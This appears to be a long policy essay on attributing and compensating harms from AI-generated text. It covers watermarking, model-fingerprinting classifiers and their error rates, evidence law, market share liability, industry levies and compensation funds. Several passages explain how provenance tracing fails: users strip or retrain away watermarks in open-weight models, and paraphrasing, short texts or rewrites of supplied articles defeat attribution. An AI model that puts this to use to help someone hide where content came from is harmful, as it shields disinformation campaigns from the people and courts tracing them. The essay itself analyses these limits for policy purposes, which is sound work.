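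Open-weight models leave the largest gap. Anyone running a copy can usually turn off a watermark that separate software adds as the model generates text. Puccetti recommends building the mark into the model's parameters instead, but users can retrain the parameters. Under the code, developers of open-source models are asked only to warn users in the documentation against removing metadata. People planning to flood a town with lies have an obvious reason to choose a model that does not mark its output, so the marked stories in a sample may come mainly from careless campaigners and law-abiding companies.

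### Treating the lack of a trace as a defect

A company that marks its output makes itself easier to sue than a rival that doesn't, which gives it a reason not to mark. *Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) proposes a rule that would reverse this incentive for sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images or videos of real people. It would have victims sue the company that built the generator, because the people who make the deepfakes are hard to find and often have no money, and Section 230 protects the platforms that carry them.

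The proposed legal basis is the ordinary law on defective design. A generator would be defective if it let people easily and anonymously create untraceable sexual deepfakes of identifiable individuals. The proposal likens such a generator to a handgun that a manufacturer sells to children without a safety catch. The company behind the generator would have to compensate the victim or, in some cases, give up its profits.

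The proposal avoids several of the obstacles in the town's case. The victim is a particular person, courts already take the injury seriously, and the claimant can point to a specific safeguard that the company left out. The proposal also gives companies a reason to add tracing before anyone is hurt.

A victim who finds an unmarked deepfake still has to show which company's tool made it, and she can't do that without the missing mark. She could argue that the fake must have come from one of the companies that don't mark their output, and ask the court to divide the loss among them. Whether that works depends on how many marks survive. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 deepfakes come from generators that mark their output and 100 from generators that don't. If 90% of marks survive, 190 fakes have no mark, and 100 of those, or 53%, came from generators that don't mark their output. If only half survive,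 550 fakes have no mark, and the same 100 make up only 18% of them.

She would also have to show that tracing would have made a difference. If the culprit is a teenager with no money, knowing his name would not have got her much compensation. Her better argument is that he would not have made the image if he had known that people could trace it to him. A mark like Claude's might not deter him, because it identifies the company and contains nothing about the user. A generator would also need account records, which raise privacy concerns for its other users.

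Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues accept that product liability may not extend to political deepfakes, because American law gives political speech its strongest protection. A court can order a company to pay for a sexual image of a schoolgirl without deciding what people may say about a candidate. They still expect political fakes to be covered indirectly, since safeguards that make a generator's sexual images traceable can make its political ones traceable too. This would help a candidate whose enemies fake a video of her arrest, but not the flooded town, where the false stories are text. A company could add every safeguard the proposal requires to its image generator and still leave its generated text unmarked.

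## Identifying models from unmarked output and records of use

If the flooded town's stories carry no watermark, an investigator can still try model fingerprinting, which identifies the model behind unmarked output from characteristic patterns in the writing. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) explains that this needs no secret key and no change to the model. A claimant's expert can therefore try it without the developer's help.

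The expert gives several models the same requests and uses most of their answers to train a classifier, a program that sorts texts by the model that produced them. The expert then tests the classifier on the remaining answers to measure how often it is right.

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify whether a text came from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek. They collected 11,000 texts from each model, using 10,000 for training and the rest for testing. The classifier was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Its accuracy was still 88.9% when they shuffled the words in every text, so much of the difference between the models is in which words they use. For example, ChatGPT tended to use "certainly" and "overall", and Claude "according to" and "based on".

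### How accuracy falls outside the laboratory

Companies replace their models every few months, and a classifier trained on one version may not recognise the next. To address this, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, adapted a language model for each of five model families to predict that family's writing. They attributed each new text to the family whose adapted model predicted it best. The method was right 99.7% of the time on familiar versions and kinds of text, and 84.3% on newer versions. Sun and colleagues' method fell from 99.6% to 72.0% on the same tests.

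*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of editing or shortening the text. The table combines the three studies, but its rows are only roughly comparable because the studies used different models and texts.

| Task | Study | Correct | By guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five chatbots, unedited text | Sun and colleagues | 97% | 20% |
| Five families, newer versions than in training | Ko and colleagues | 84% | 20% |
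| The same, with new kinds of text as well | Ko and colleagues | 74% | 20% |
| Four sizes of one company's model | Sun and colleagues | 60% | 25% |
| Eight families, unedited text | Modarres and colleagues | 81% | 12.5% |
| Eight families, fully paraphrased | Modarres and colleagues | 72% | 12.5% |
| The same, without formatting or punctuation | Modarres and colleagues | 56% | 12.5% |
| The same, with only 50 words | Modarres and colleagues | 22–27% | 12.5% |
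| Eight families, rewriting a text someone supplied | Modarres and colleagues | 36% | 12.5% |

The last row may matter most to the town. If a campaigner pastes in a real article and asks a model to change only the polling place, little of the wording comes from the model, so the classifier has little evidence of which model was used.

Altered copies of open-weight models pose a separate difficulty. Modarres and colleagues fine-tuned two such models by training them further on mathematics problems. The more strongly they applied the changes, the easier it became to tell the copy from the original. But their classifier had examples of both, and nobody else has examples of a copy that a campaigner altered in private.

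Training two models on the same data can also make their outputs hard to tell apart. When Sun and colleagues trained two different base models on the same ChatGPT conversations, their accuracy in distinguishing the two fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing gives 50%.

### Models the classifier has never seen

A basic classifier has to pick one of the models on its list, even when none of them wrote the text. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data, their classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's texts to ChatGPT. When Ko and colleagues made their program choose among GPT, Claude and Gemini for texts by other companies' models, it assigned 90.6% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's texts to GPT and 85.2% of Kimi-K2.6's to Claude. In a lawsuit, such errors could make OpenAI and Anthropic pay for text that Chinese models wrote. The results do not prove that anyone copied a rival's output.

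The obvious remedy is to let the classifier answer "none of these" when its confidence is low. *MultiGhostBench* (Greco, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 928 AI-written books in six languages, leaving out one of the five models at a time. Performance usually fell more for an unseen model than for an unfamiliar genre. In three of the languages, one leading classifier did worse on the unseen model when it had more training data. *MultiGhostBench* suggests that the classifier became overconfident and assigned the unknown model's books to a known one. The books averaged about 59,000 words, so the classifiers had far more evidence than a fake news story provides.

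The same problem arises with image generators. In *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026), researchers trained a classifier on 17 generators and withheld another 10. Given one image from a training generator and one from a withheld generator, the classifier assigned higher confidence to the first roughly 90% of the time. It did worst on fine-tuned versions of the generators it was trained on, such as an altered copy of an open-weight model.

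### Estimating shares with an imperfect classifier

A classifier too weak to settle who wrote one story can still estimate how many stories each model wrote. Suppose models A and B wrote all the false stories in a large collection. The classifier recognises A's stories 90% of the time and B's 80% of the time, so it wrongly labels 20% of B's stories as A's. It labels 55% of the whole collection as A's. If *a* is A's true share, then

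0.9*a* + 0.2(1 − *a*) = 0.55,

so 0.7*a* = 0.35 and *a* is 50%. This is the same correction that an expert would make for watermarks that disappear.

The margin of error is about 7 percentage points for 400 stories and 1.4 points for 10,000. The chance that any one story labelled A came from A depends on A's share of the stories. It is 82% here, but it would be 33% if A had written only 10% of them.

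A larger sample does not correct an estimate based on the wrong error rates for the classifier. Suppose B's developer had released a new version, and the classifier recognised only 65% of its stories. A's true share would then be 36%, and testing a million stories would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

An unknown third model can do more damage. Suppose A wrote 20% of the stories, B 45% and C 35%, and the classifier, which has no category for C, labels 80% of C's stories as A's. The proportion labelled A is

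0.9 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.55.

An expert who knows only about A and B would see the same 55% as before and conclude that each wrote half. If the developers owe $200,000 in total, A's developer pays $100,000 instead of $40,000, B's pays $100,000 instead of $90,000, and C's pays nothing instead of $70,000.

People may also have written some of the stories, so the expert would have to remove those first, which is easier than telling models apart. In tests by Ko and colleagues, their method separated AI text from human text almost perfectly, even for newer models. Older detectors that they had not trained on similar material did far worse.

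### Studies of AI-assisted writing

Researchers already use this reasoning to estimate how much of a large body of text involves AI. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes one method, in which researchers give a model the instructions that human authors received and collect its output. They measure how often words appear in that output and in known human text, then find the mixture of the two that best fits the documents they are studying. They never classify single documents, because detectors are unreliable on them. In an early application, researchers found that AI had written or substantially changed 6.5% to 16.9% of the text in peer reviews for AI conferences, according to *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026).

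Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, extended the method to text from outside universities. By the second half of 2024, AI accounted for about 18% of the text in American consumers' complaints about financial companies, up to 24% in corporate press releases and 14% in United Nations press releases. It accounted for just under 10% in small firms' job advertisements, where the data ended in October 2023. The method attributed to AI about 1.5% of the text in complaints written before ChatGPT existed, which gives an idea of its error.

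Adoption seemed to level off in those data, but newer figures for science are much higher. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak studied nearly 1.2 million papers for *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026). They tracked 379 words that had become unusually common since ChatGPT's release, and used the trend from 2018 to 2022 to predict how common each would have been without it. By December 2025, 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers showed signs of AI assistance.

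The word "these", for example, appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, compared with the 33% expected from the earlier trend. The 17-point gap is a minimum for the share of abstracts written with AI assistance, but it is too low because some of those abstracts would have contained the word anyway. If every AI-assisted abstract contained it, the share would be 17/67, or 25%, and if some did not, the share would be higher. Combining many words raises the minimum further. Earlier studies that relied on the gap alone estimated 12% to 16% for 2024, whereas Holzwarth and colleagues now estimate 31% for abstracts and 52% for full papers.

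A defendant could use these revisions to dispute the estimates, along with two earlier studies that used mixtures of human and AI text. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that those studies reached 35% and 18% for the same computer science abstracts because they used different models and prompts. A choice like that could double or halve what a company owes. The trend from before ChatGPT also becomes a poorer guide each year, since people may pick up words from AI or start to avoid them.

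None of these studies shows which company's model helped. Sun and colleagues suggest that classifiers could reveal how widely people use each model, beyond what the companies report. The town's expert could run such a classifier on the false stories alone to estimate how widely each model was used for them.

### Purchase records and usage logs

When translators lose work to AI, there is no comparable text to examine, but their clients have invoices that name the supplier. An invoice may name only the company that sold the software, not the company whose model the software runs on. It is harder to establish what each client would have done without AI.

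Records of use can help a little in showing whether AI caused a loss. Suppose a client sent a translator 50,000 words a month until March, subscribed to an AI service in April and sent her nothing from May. The dates support her claim that AI replaced her. But if the service's log shows that the client translated 200,000 words a month, it would probably never have paid her to translate at least 150,000 of them, so usage is a poor measure of her lost income. And if the client had also halved its budget in April, a court could not tell from the log which change led the client to drop her.

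Logs are more useful for false stories. A developer that stores its model's output can search it for each of the town's stories, by meaning as well as by exact wording. Krishna and colleagues (2023) proposed this kind of search as a defence against paraphrasing. The search finds nothing if the developer has deleted the text, or if someone ran the model on their own computer.

### Laws that make employers report AI layoffs

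Several American states have added a question to the notices that employers must give before mass layoffs, asking whether AI is behind the layoffs. New York has asked it since 2025, and Connecticut's law took effect in October 2026, according to Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026). California's governor signed a similar law on 30 September 2026, which takes effect in July 2027 and will also require the state to publish a quarterly summary of jobs lost to technology. The law does not change the size of layoff that triggers a notice, the 60-day notice period or the penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*.

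New York's experience so far is discouraging. Giella reports that no employer cited AI in a notice during the first year, although employers across the country have publicly blamed AI for more than 140,000 job cuts in 2026. The figures cover different places and kinds of announcement, but an employer has more reason to tell investors than the state that it is using AI. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella quotes, thinks the question will achieve little without clear guidance on what counts and whether employers have to answer.

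Other proposals would go beyond layoff notices. In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and practices, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would make businesses and federal agencies tell the Department of Labor about layoffs linked to AI.

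A truthful notice would help the workers it covers as much as a public announcement would, but it would not reach freelancers such as the translators or young people whom a company never hired.

### What a court would admit

In American federal courts, expert testimony based on a classifier would have to satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The judge must find it more likely than not that the testimony rests on enough data and reliable methods, and that the expert applied those methods reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to consider, among other things, whether anyone had tested a method and what its known error rate was.

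The relevant error rate is the one for texts like those in the case. A classifier that scored 97% in a study where the true model was always on the list may do much worse on the town's stories. The expert should test it on local news articles of the same length, generated by the model versions available at the time. Some of the articles should be edited, and some should come from models that are not on the classifier's list. Modarres and colleagues warn against using their method as a "standalone basis for decisions about individuals", and the developer's lawyers would quote that warning.

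A federal committee has considered a separate rule, Rule 707, for AI output that a party presents without an expert. The latest draft would normally require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence. In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the rule yet, according to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* by its chair, Judge Jesse Furman (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the rule could not take effect for more than three years, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are now close to shelving the project. The delay should not matter much to the town, because it would need an expert anyway and Furman confirms that Rule 702 already applies when an expert relies on AI.

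A claimant can usually demand a developer's watermark key, stored output or old models only after filing a lawsuit, which is a problem for a town that does not know whom to sue. Under *Norwich Pharmacal v Customs and Excise* (1974), English courts can act before then by ordering someone who became involved in another person's wrongdoing, even innocently, to identify the wrongdoer.

Logs contain other people's private conversations, but courts can still order developers to disclose them. In the copyright litigation between news publishers and OpenAI, a federal court in New York ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing details that identified users. The town could make a narrower request, giving each developer the 500 stories and having a neutral expert search the logs for them, so that nobody on the town's side reads anyone else's messages.

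A court might accept an estimate of each model's share of the stories more readily than a claim that a particular model wrote one story. In a suit by the state, the classifier's errors on single stories would matter little if the expert had measured them properly. But a resident suing over one fake polling notice would need to know which model wrote it, and a classifier could not determine that from 50 edited words.

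### What better tracing does to market share liability

If tools could trace every story, the town could sue each developer for its own stories, and market share liability would be unnecessary. Tracing works best when companies mark their output and keep records, so the untraced stories come mainly from companies that do neither.

Suppose developers A, B and C each account for 100 of 300 false stories. A and B mark their output and 90% of the marks survive, while C marks nothing. The town traces 90 stories to A and 90 to B, which leaves 120. If a court divides those equally because the companies have equal market shares, A and B each pay for 130 stories and C pays for 40, so A and B cover 60 of C's stories because they marked their output. The court can avoid this by subtracting the traced stories from each company's share of all 300, so that A and B each owe for 10 more stories and C owes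 for 100.

This correction doesn't help if C is a collection of anonymous people running open-weight models. With better tracing, market share liability would then apply only to stories for which nobody can be made to pay.

Fingerprinting reduces the problem a little because it works even when a developer has not marked its model's output. An expert can download an open-weight model years later and generate as many examples as the classifier needs, which may be impossible with a commercial model that its developer has withdrawn. Fingerprinting would at least show how large a share the town cannot collect.

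Partial tracing could also harm a claimant, since market share liability is for people who cannot identify the maker. One developer might argue that a classifier with 74% accuracy has identified another developer's model, while the other developer might argue that 74% is not good enough.

### Origin is not cause

Even if a court knew for certain which model generated a false story, it would not know whether the story had any effect. Suppose model A wrote 300 false stories that ten people each read, and model B wrote 30 that a thousand people each read. A wrote 91% of the stories but accounts for only 9% of the readings. A court that divided the damages by number of stories would charge A's developer about ten times too much. It could correct this with social networks' records if they showed how many people opened each story.

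Even a record that a resident opened a fake polling notice would not show that she believed it or would otherwise have voted. The town hall could prove its loss more easily, because it paid to correct the stories whether or not anyone believed them. If it recorded which stories it corrected and the cost of each correction, knowing which developer's model produced each story would give it most of what it would need to calculate each developer's share of the cost.

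## Levies, funds and statutes that do without proof of the source

Legislatures have sometimes compensated people without requiring proof of whose product caused their loss. They collect money from a whole industry and pay anyone who meets conditions set by statute. New Jersey's highest court considered such a fund when it refused to apply market share liability to a childhood vaccine. These schemes usually still require some proof, and some require proof that the town or the translators lack.

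### A charge on every dose

The US taxes each dose of a routine childhood vaccine at 75 cents for every disease it prevents, so a dose against measles, mumps and rubella carries a tax of $2.25. The money goes into a trust fund. An injured child's family claims against the government instead of the manufacturer, and doesn't have to say who made the vaccine or show that anyone was careless.

A table makes causation easier for the family to establish. It lists injuries and how soon after the vaccination each must appear, such as a severe allergic reaction within four hours. If the child's injury fits the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. For any other injury, the family must prove causation on the balance of probabilities. But about 60% of the fund's awards are settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused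 the injury, according to *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*.

### Polluted land and nuclear accidents

Under the Superfund law of 1980, companies that owned a polluted site or sent waste there pay to clean it up, even if they broke no rule at the time. The government doesn't have to show whose waste leaked. A company can owe the whole cost unless it shows a reasonable basis for dividing it, which is a harsher default than *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* suggests.

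In *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), two railways showed a reasonable basis for dividing the harm. Their land made up 19% of the site, the polluter had used it for 45% of the time it was in business, and the chemicals spilled there accounted for about two-thirds of the pollution. The trial judge multiplied these figures to get about 6%, then raised the result by half to allow for error. The Supreme Court upheld his decision to hold the railways liable for 9% of the cleanup costs.

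Superfund also taxes oil and chemicals to help pay for sites where nobody responsible can be made to pay. Congress let this tax lapse in 1995 and revived it in the 2020s. A similar tax on AI could cover the share that the town can't collect, such as the $80,000 in the example where anonymous users of open-weight models wrote 40% of the AI stories.

American nuclear insurance spreads losses too large for one company across the industry. Each nuclear site carries $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, the owner of every reactor in the country contributes up to about $158 million per reactor. With some 95 reactors, that adds about $15 billion. After a serious accident, owners can't avoid liability by proving that they were careful, but claimants must still show that the accident caused their losses. Because owners may have to pay for accidents at other plants, they have a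 reason to watch each other, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 they set up a body to inspect one another's plants.

The pool is a poor model for an untraceable harm, though, because everyone knows which reactor failed.

### Climate laws in Vermont and New York

Two states have charged an industry for a diffuse harm without proof of fault. Vermont passed the first climate cost-recovery law in 2024 after catastrophic floods the previous summer and modelled it on Superfund, according to Insurance Journal's *Vermont Defends Its Climate Superfund Law Against Trump Administration Lawsuit* (2026).

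New York followed with a plan to raise $75 billion over 25 years for flood protection, drainage and similar work. Its law applies to companies responsible for more than a billion tons of greenhouse gases worldwide from 2000 through 2024 (*New York appeals climate Superfund rulings with $75 billion funding plan*, 2026). The state bills each company according to its share of the emissions. A company with a 4% share would owe $3 billion, or $120 million a year, and nobody would have to link its emissions to a particular flood.

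Federal courts have blocked New York's climate superfund law twice. On 31 August 2026, in *West Virginia v. James*, Chief Judge Brenda Sannes held that the federal Clean Air Act overrides it. Holland & Knight (2026) report that she saw no real difference between the law and the climate claims that a federal appeals court had rejected in *City of New York v. Chevron* (2021). She also held that billing foreign producers would intrude on foreign affairs, so the state could not do it. A second judge ruled against the law in September, according to Law360's *NY's Landmark Climate Change Superfund Blocked Again*. New York is appealing both decisions.

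Vermont's lawyer argues that the state is raising revenue and protecting its residents, as states have always done, and not regulating emissions (WTOP's *Vermont defends its landmark climate superfund law against Trump administration lawsuit*, 2026). A federal court heard two challenges to the law in March 2026 and had not ruled when Gravel2Gavel's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York’s Climate Superfund Act* appeared. The 2021 decision is a problem for Vermont too, because it is in the same federal circuit as New York.

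The US Supreme Court could change this in *Suncor v. Boulder*, a suit by local governments in Colorado against oil companies, which it heard on 5 October 2026. Its ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar claims go ahead, according to *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026). Law360's *Justices Unsure Climate Lawsuits Are A Constitutional Matter* reports that the justices seemed reluctant to say that the Constitution forbids such suits, but also questioned whether the suits could be sustained.

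| Scheme | Who pays | Who receives the money | What someone must still prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| US vaccine fund | Manufacturers, by the dose | Injured patients | The vaccination, and either a listed injury in time or causation |
| Superfund | Companies linked to the site; oil and chemical companies through a tax | Whoever cleans up the site | The company's link to the site, and the cost |
| US nuclear insurance | The site's insurers, then every reactor owner | Victims of the accident | That the accident caused the loss |
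| New York's climate law (blocked) | Large fossil fuel companies, by share of emissions | The state, for protective works | The company's emissions |

The Clean Air Act would not stop a state from charging AI developers. But Barclay Damon's *NDNY Strikes Down NYS Climate Superfund Law* (2026) quotes Judge Sannes on seeking damages for "the cumulative impact of conduct" in almost every jurisdiction at once, and a state levy on worldwide AI use would be open to the same objection. A levy on use within the state would be safer, but the federal Internet Tax Freedom Act forbids states to tax electronic commerce more heavily than the same service sold another way. A state might therefore not be able to tax AI translation without also taxing human translation.

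### A fund for displaced workers

Of the vaccine fund's features, its table would help the translators most. A legislature could list occupations in which AI now does much of the work and pay people in them whose income has fallen by half within two years. A translator could prove both conditions from her tax returns. She would not need to show which model her clients used or that using it was wrong.

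The table would also cover people whom AI did not hurt. Suppose each of the 150 translators who lost their main client, 50 of them because of AI, lost $20,000. Paying everyone in full would cost $3 million, and $2 million of that would go to people who would have lost the work anyway. Paying everyone a third of their loss would cost $1 million, which matches the harm AI did, but the 50 whom AI did hurt would still bear two-thirds of theirs.

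American compensation for radiation exposure is more generous when the cause is uncertain. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* points out that it pays once the exposure is as likely as not to have caused the illness. In the scheme for nuclear weapons workers, officials estimate a range for the probability that radiation caused a cancer, and pay if the upper end, at 99% confidence, reaches 50%. Poor data, which widen the range, therefore help the worker. Under a similar rule, all 150 translators would qualify if economists put AI's part in their losses at a third, with a range from 5% to 60%, even though they would all lose in court.

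The US has tried something similar for trade. Trade Adjustment Assistance gave retraining and income support to workers whose jobs had gone because of foreign competition. The Department of Labor had to find that imports had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs, which meant that they were an important cause but not necessarily the largest. General taxes paid for it, and it stopped taking new groups of workers in 2022, when Congress failed to renew it. It certified groups of employees, so a copy of it for AI would miss freelancers and young people whom nobody hired.

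Several people have suggested ways to raise the money from AI, mostly without a rate:

- In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model could go to the government for redistribution. This was an idea in an interview.
- In September 2025 Senator Mark Kelly published a plan for an "AI Horizon Fund", into which leading AI companies would pay for things such as retraining and infrastructure. It was a policy paper and fixed no rate.
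- In October 2025 a report by Senator Bernie Sanders's committee staff recommended a "robot tax" on large companies, with the proceeds going to workers. It also set no rate.
- The same month Anthropic published a list of ideas to study, including taxes on tokens or computing, an AI version of Trade Adjustment Assistance, and national wealth funds with stakes in AI.

Amodei's 3% levy would raise $1.5 billion a year from an industry with revenue of $50 billion, enough to pay $20,000 each to 75,000 people. It would not save many jobs, because a client who can replace a $500 translation with a $50 one will hardly change their mind if the price rises to $51.50.

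Charging only developers would raise too little in that example, because most of the gain goes to the client. Even a tax that took all of the developer's $50 would cover only a tenth of the translator's loss. If the aim is for the people who gain from AI to compensate those who lose, a general tax on business profits would reach more of the gain. I think it would also be a more honest basis for compensation, since neither the developer nor the client has done the translator a legal wrong.

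A public wealth fund pays people regardless of what they lost. Alaska invests part of its oil revenue and has paid its residents a dividend since 1982. If a national fund held shares in AI companies and paid a similar dividend, the translator would not have to prove her loss or its source, but she would receive the same amount as the client who dropped her.

### Paying for corrections

Most residents of the flooded town have no loss that a fund's administrators could easily price. One read a false story and ignored it, another was confused for an afternoon, and a third did not vote. Small payments to all of them would do little good, and the administrators could hardly tell who deserved one.

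The fund could instead pay for public remedies, as New York planned to do with its climate money. The town hall could claim the cost of its corrections by showing that false stories about the vote were circulating and that it spent a reasonable amount answering them. It would not have to show that AI wrote the stories. If the legislature wanted developers to pay only for AI's part, the fund could cover 40% of the $500,000, based on a statewide estimate of AI's share. The fund could also spend some of its money before the next vote to post every household the address of its polling place, staff a telephone line, or pay local reporters to check rumours.

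Officials should not decide which political claims deserve a correction. A fund limited to correcting claims about where, when and how to vote would mostly avoid this, because those questions have official answers. The tax itself could be challenged under the First Amendment. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, and a developer might argue that a tax on generated text is much the same. A tax on all AI services would be easier to defend.

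Private insurance is unlikely to cover these diffuse harms. Tran (2026) sorts risks by their complexity and how quickly someone must respond in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*. Insurers cope well when victims are easy to identify and losses are easy to measure, as with some financial losses from chatbot errors. Tran puts the gradual erosion of reliable information at the other extreme, alongside environmental damage. Governments and companies tend to spend too little on such problems because each can leave the cost to others.

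### Compensation across borders

The stories might also come from a company or a campaigner abroad. Tran looks at how countries have shared other risks of this kind. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international schemes paid people injured by vaccines without requiring proof of fault, including in places with weak courts or none. In Europe, the Paris Convention on nuclear accidents provides three layers of cover: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states together.

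Tran identifies principles that might carry over to AI, such as liability without fault and pooled funds, but deliberately proposes no design. The nuclear treaties send every claim to the reactor's operator. AI has no obvious equivalent, since a small company in a poor country may be running a model built elsewhere by a much larger company. Tran thinks choosing whom to charge may be nearly infeasible.

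Tran's other main doubt is about government backing for such a fund. The public would carry the losses while companies kept the profits, and companies that expected a rescue might take more risks. Governments accept this for vaccines because vaccination benefits everyone, but the case is weaker for a commercial chatbot. An industry levy addresses part of the objection, as long as taxpayers don't cover any shortfall.

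### What current liability bills leave out

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* presents the vaccine tax and pooled nuclear insurance as additions to ordinary liability. It proposes them as a way to divide responsibility among the companies behind one system. Most recent bills also focus on this problem.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* in July 2026 as a model bill for states to adopt. It is among the proposals most favourable to victims. The bill treats an advanced AI model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. If the model is defective and causes harm, everyone in its supply chain whose conduct was a close enough cause of the harm is jointly and severally liable. A developer can't use a contract to shift its liability to its customers.

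The bill solves much of the problem of altered copies. A developer escapes liability if it proves that someone else's changes caused the harm, unless it should have expected those changes. A company that released an open-weight model knowing that people would remove its safeguards would probably still be liable.

But joint liability extends only along the supply chain of "a frontier AI model that caused harm", so the town would first have to identify the model. The bill requires developers to keep records for six years, including logs of how the model behaved. If a developer can't produce them, a court could infer that the model was defective, for example that its safeguards were poor, but the bill doesn't let the court infer that this model wrote the stories. Adding a presumption that it did would help the town more than the rest of the bill does. The bill doesn't help the translators, because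 they are harmed by models that work well.

Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions has the same limit. According to Nguyen and colleagues, courts hearing discrimination claims under the law divide fault between the system's developer and its deployer based on how much each was to blame.

### What mock jurors did with the blame

Nguyen and colleagues also want joint liability, and they tested whether jurors would abuse it. Each of their 199 American participants judged two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and some deleted business data. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself, then divided it again after learning that the AI could not bear any.

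One juror in the manuscript case first assigned 10% of the responsibility to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When the AI was removed from the allocation, the juror gave the victim 25%, the deployer 30% and the user 45%. The deployer's share fell, although it would have risen to 55% if the deployer had absorbed the AI's share. If the loss were $100,000 and the user had no money, the victim would collect $30,000 under several liability instead of $55,000. Under joint and several liability, she would collect $75,000 instead of $90,000.

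Jurors blamed the AI in 97 of the 389 usable verdicts. In 71 of those 97 (73%), some of that blame ended up with the victim or the user. The figure was 27% without the jurors who simply scaled up everyone else's share in proportion.

In the last round, the researchers told some jurors about a rule, such as joint liability, under which a small change in fault could greatly change who paid. Only 10 of 258 verdicts (3.9%) crossed the fault threshold that would change who paid, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) among jurors who had not heard of such a rule. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that jurors would be unlikely to invent fault just to make a rich company pay. They recommend joint and several liability for deployers and users who were careless with generative AI.

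The result is reassuring but imprecise. For one of the four rules, the data are compatible with an increase of up to 15 percentage points in verdicts that favour the victim. Real jurors also deliberate before they decide. The cases involved a single known AI system, and nobody has tested how jurors would treat ten developers when the story may have come from one of them or from none. A fund would avoid this question because no jury would have to divide the blame.

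### Careful companies, useful products and free copies

A flat levy charges a developer with good safeguards as much as a careless rival of the same size, so it gives neither a reason to improve. American unemployment insurance avoids this by taxing an employer more when more of its former workers claim benefits. A fund for untraceable harm can't link claims to particular developers, but it could base each developer's rate on independent tests, using the same risk-weighted shares that a court might. Companies would then try to do well on the tests, which is useful only if the tests resemble what campaigners actually ask for. The legislature could also let people sue over any harm they can trace, so that careless developers still pay more than the levy.

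A levy also taxes a lot of harmless work. In the example of the 10,000 articles, 94% of the tax on the AI-written ones would fall on match reports, property listings and other harmless text. The vaccine tax has the same defect, and far more of what it taxes does good, but it is tolerable because it is small. A small levy might be enough for false content, since corrections are fairly cheap. Replacing lost income would cost much more, and a higher levy would discourage more useful work.

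Open-weight models are the hardest to tax because a downloaded copy earns its developer nothing. European countries faced a similar problem when people copied music and books at home. Nobody could trace the copies, so many countries put a levy on recorders, blank discs and other equipment, and used surveys and sales figures to divide the money among authors and performers. The AI equivalent would be a tax on chips or computing time, which anyone who runs a large model needs.

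A tax on computing would also fall on weather forecasters and film studios. In *Padawan v SGAE* (2010), the EU's highest court ruled that countries could not apply the charge for private copying to equipment clearly meant for other uses, such as discs sold to businesses. The tax would need similar exemptions, and somebody would have to check what each data centre was doing. It would collect a fair amount from companies that translate millions of words on open-weight models, but almost nothing from a campaigner who generates 300 fake stories on a laptop, so it would not deter him.
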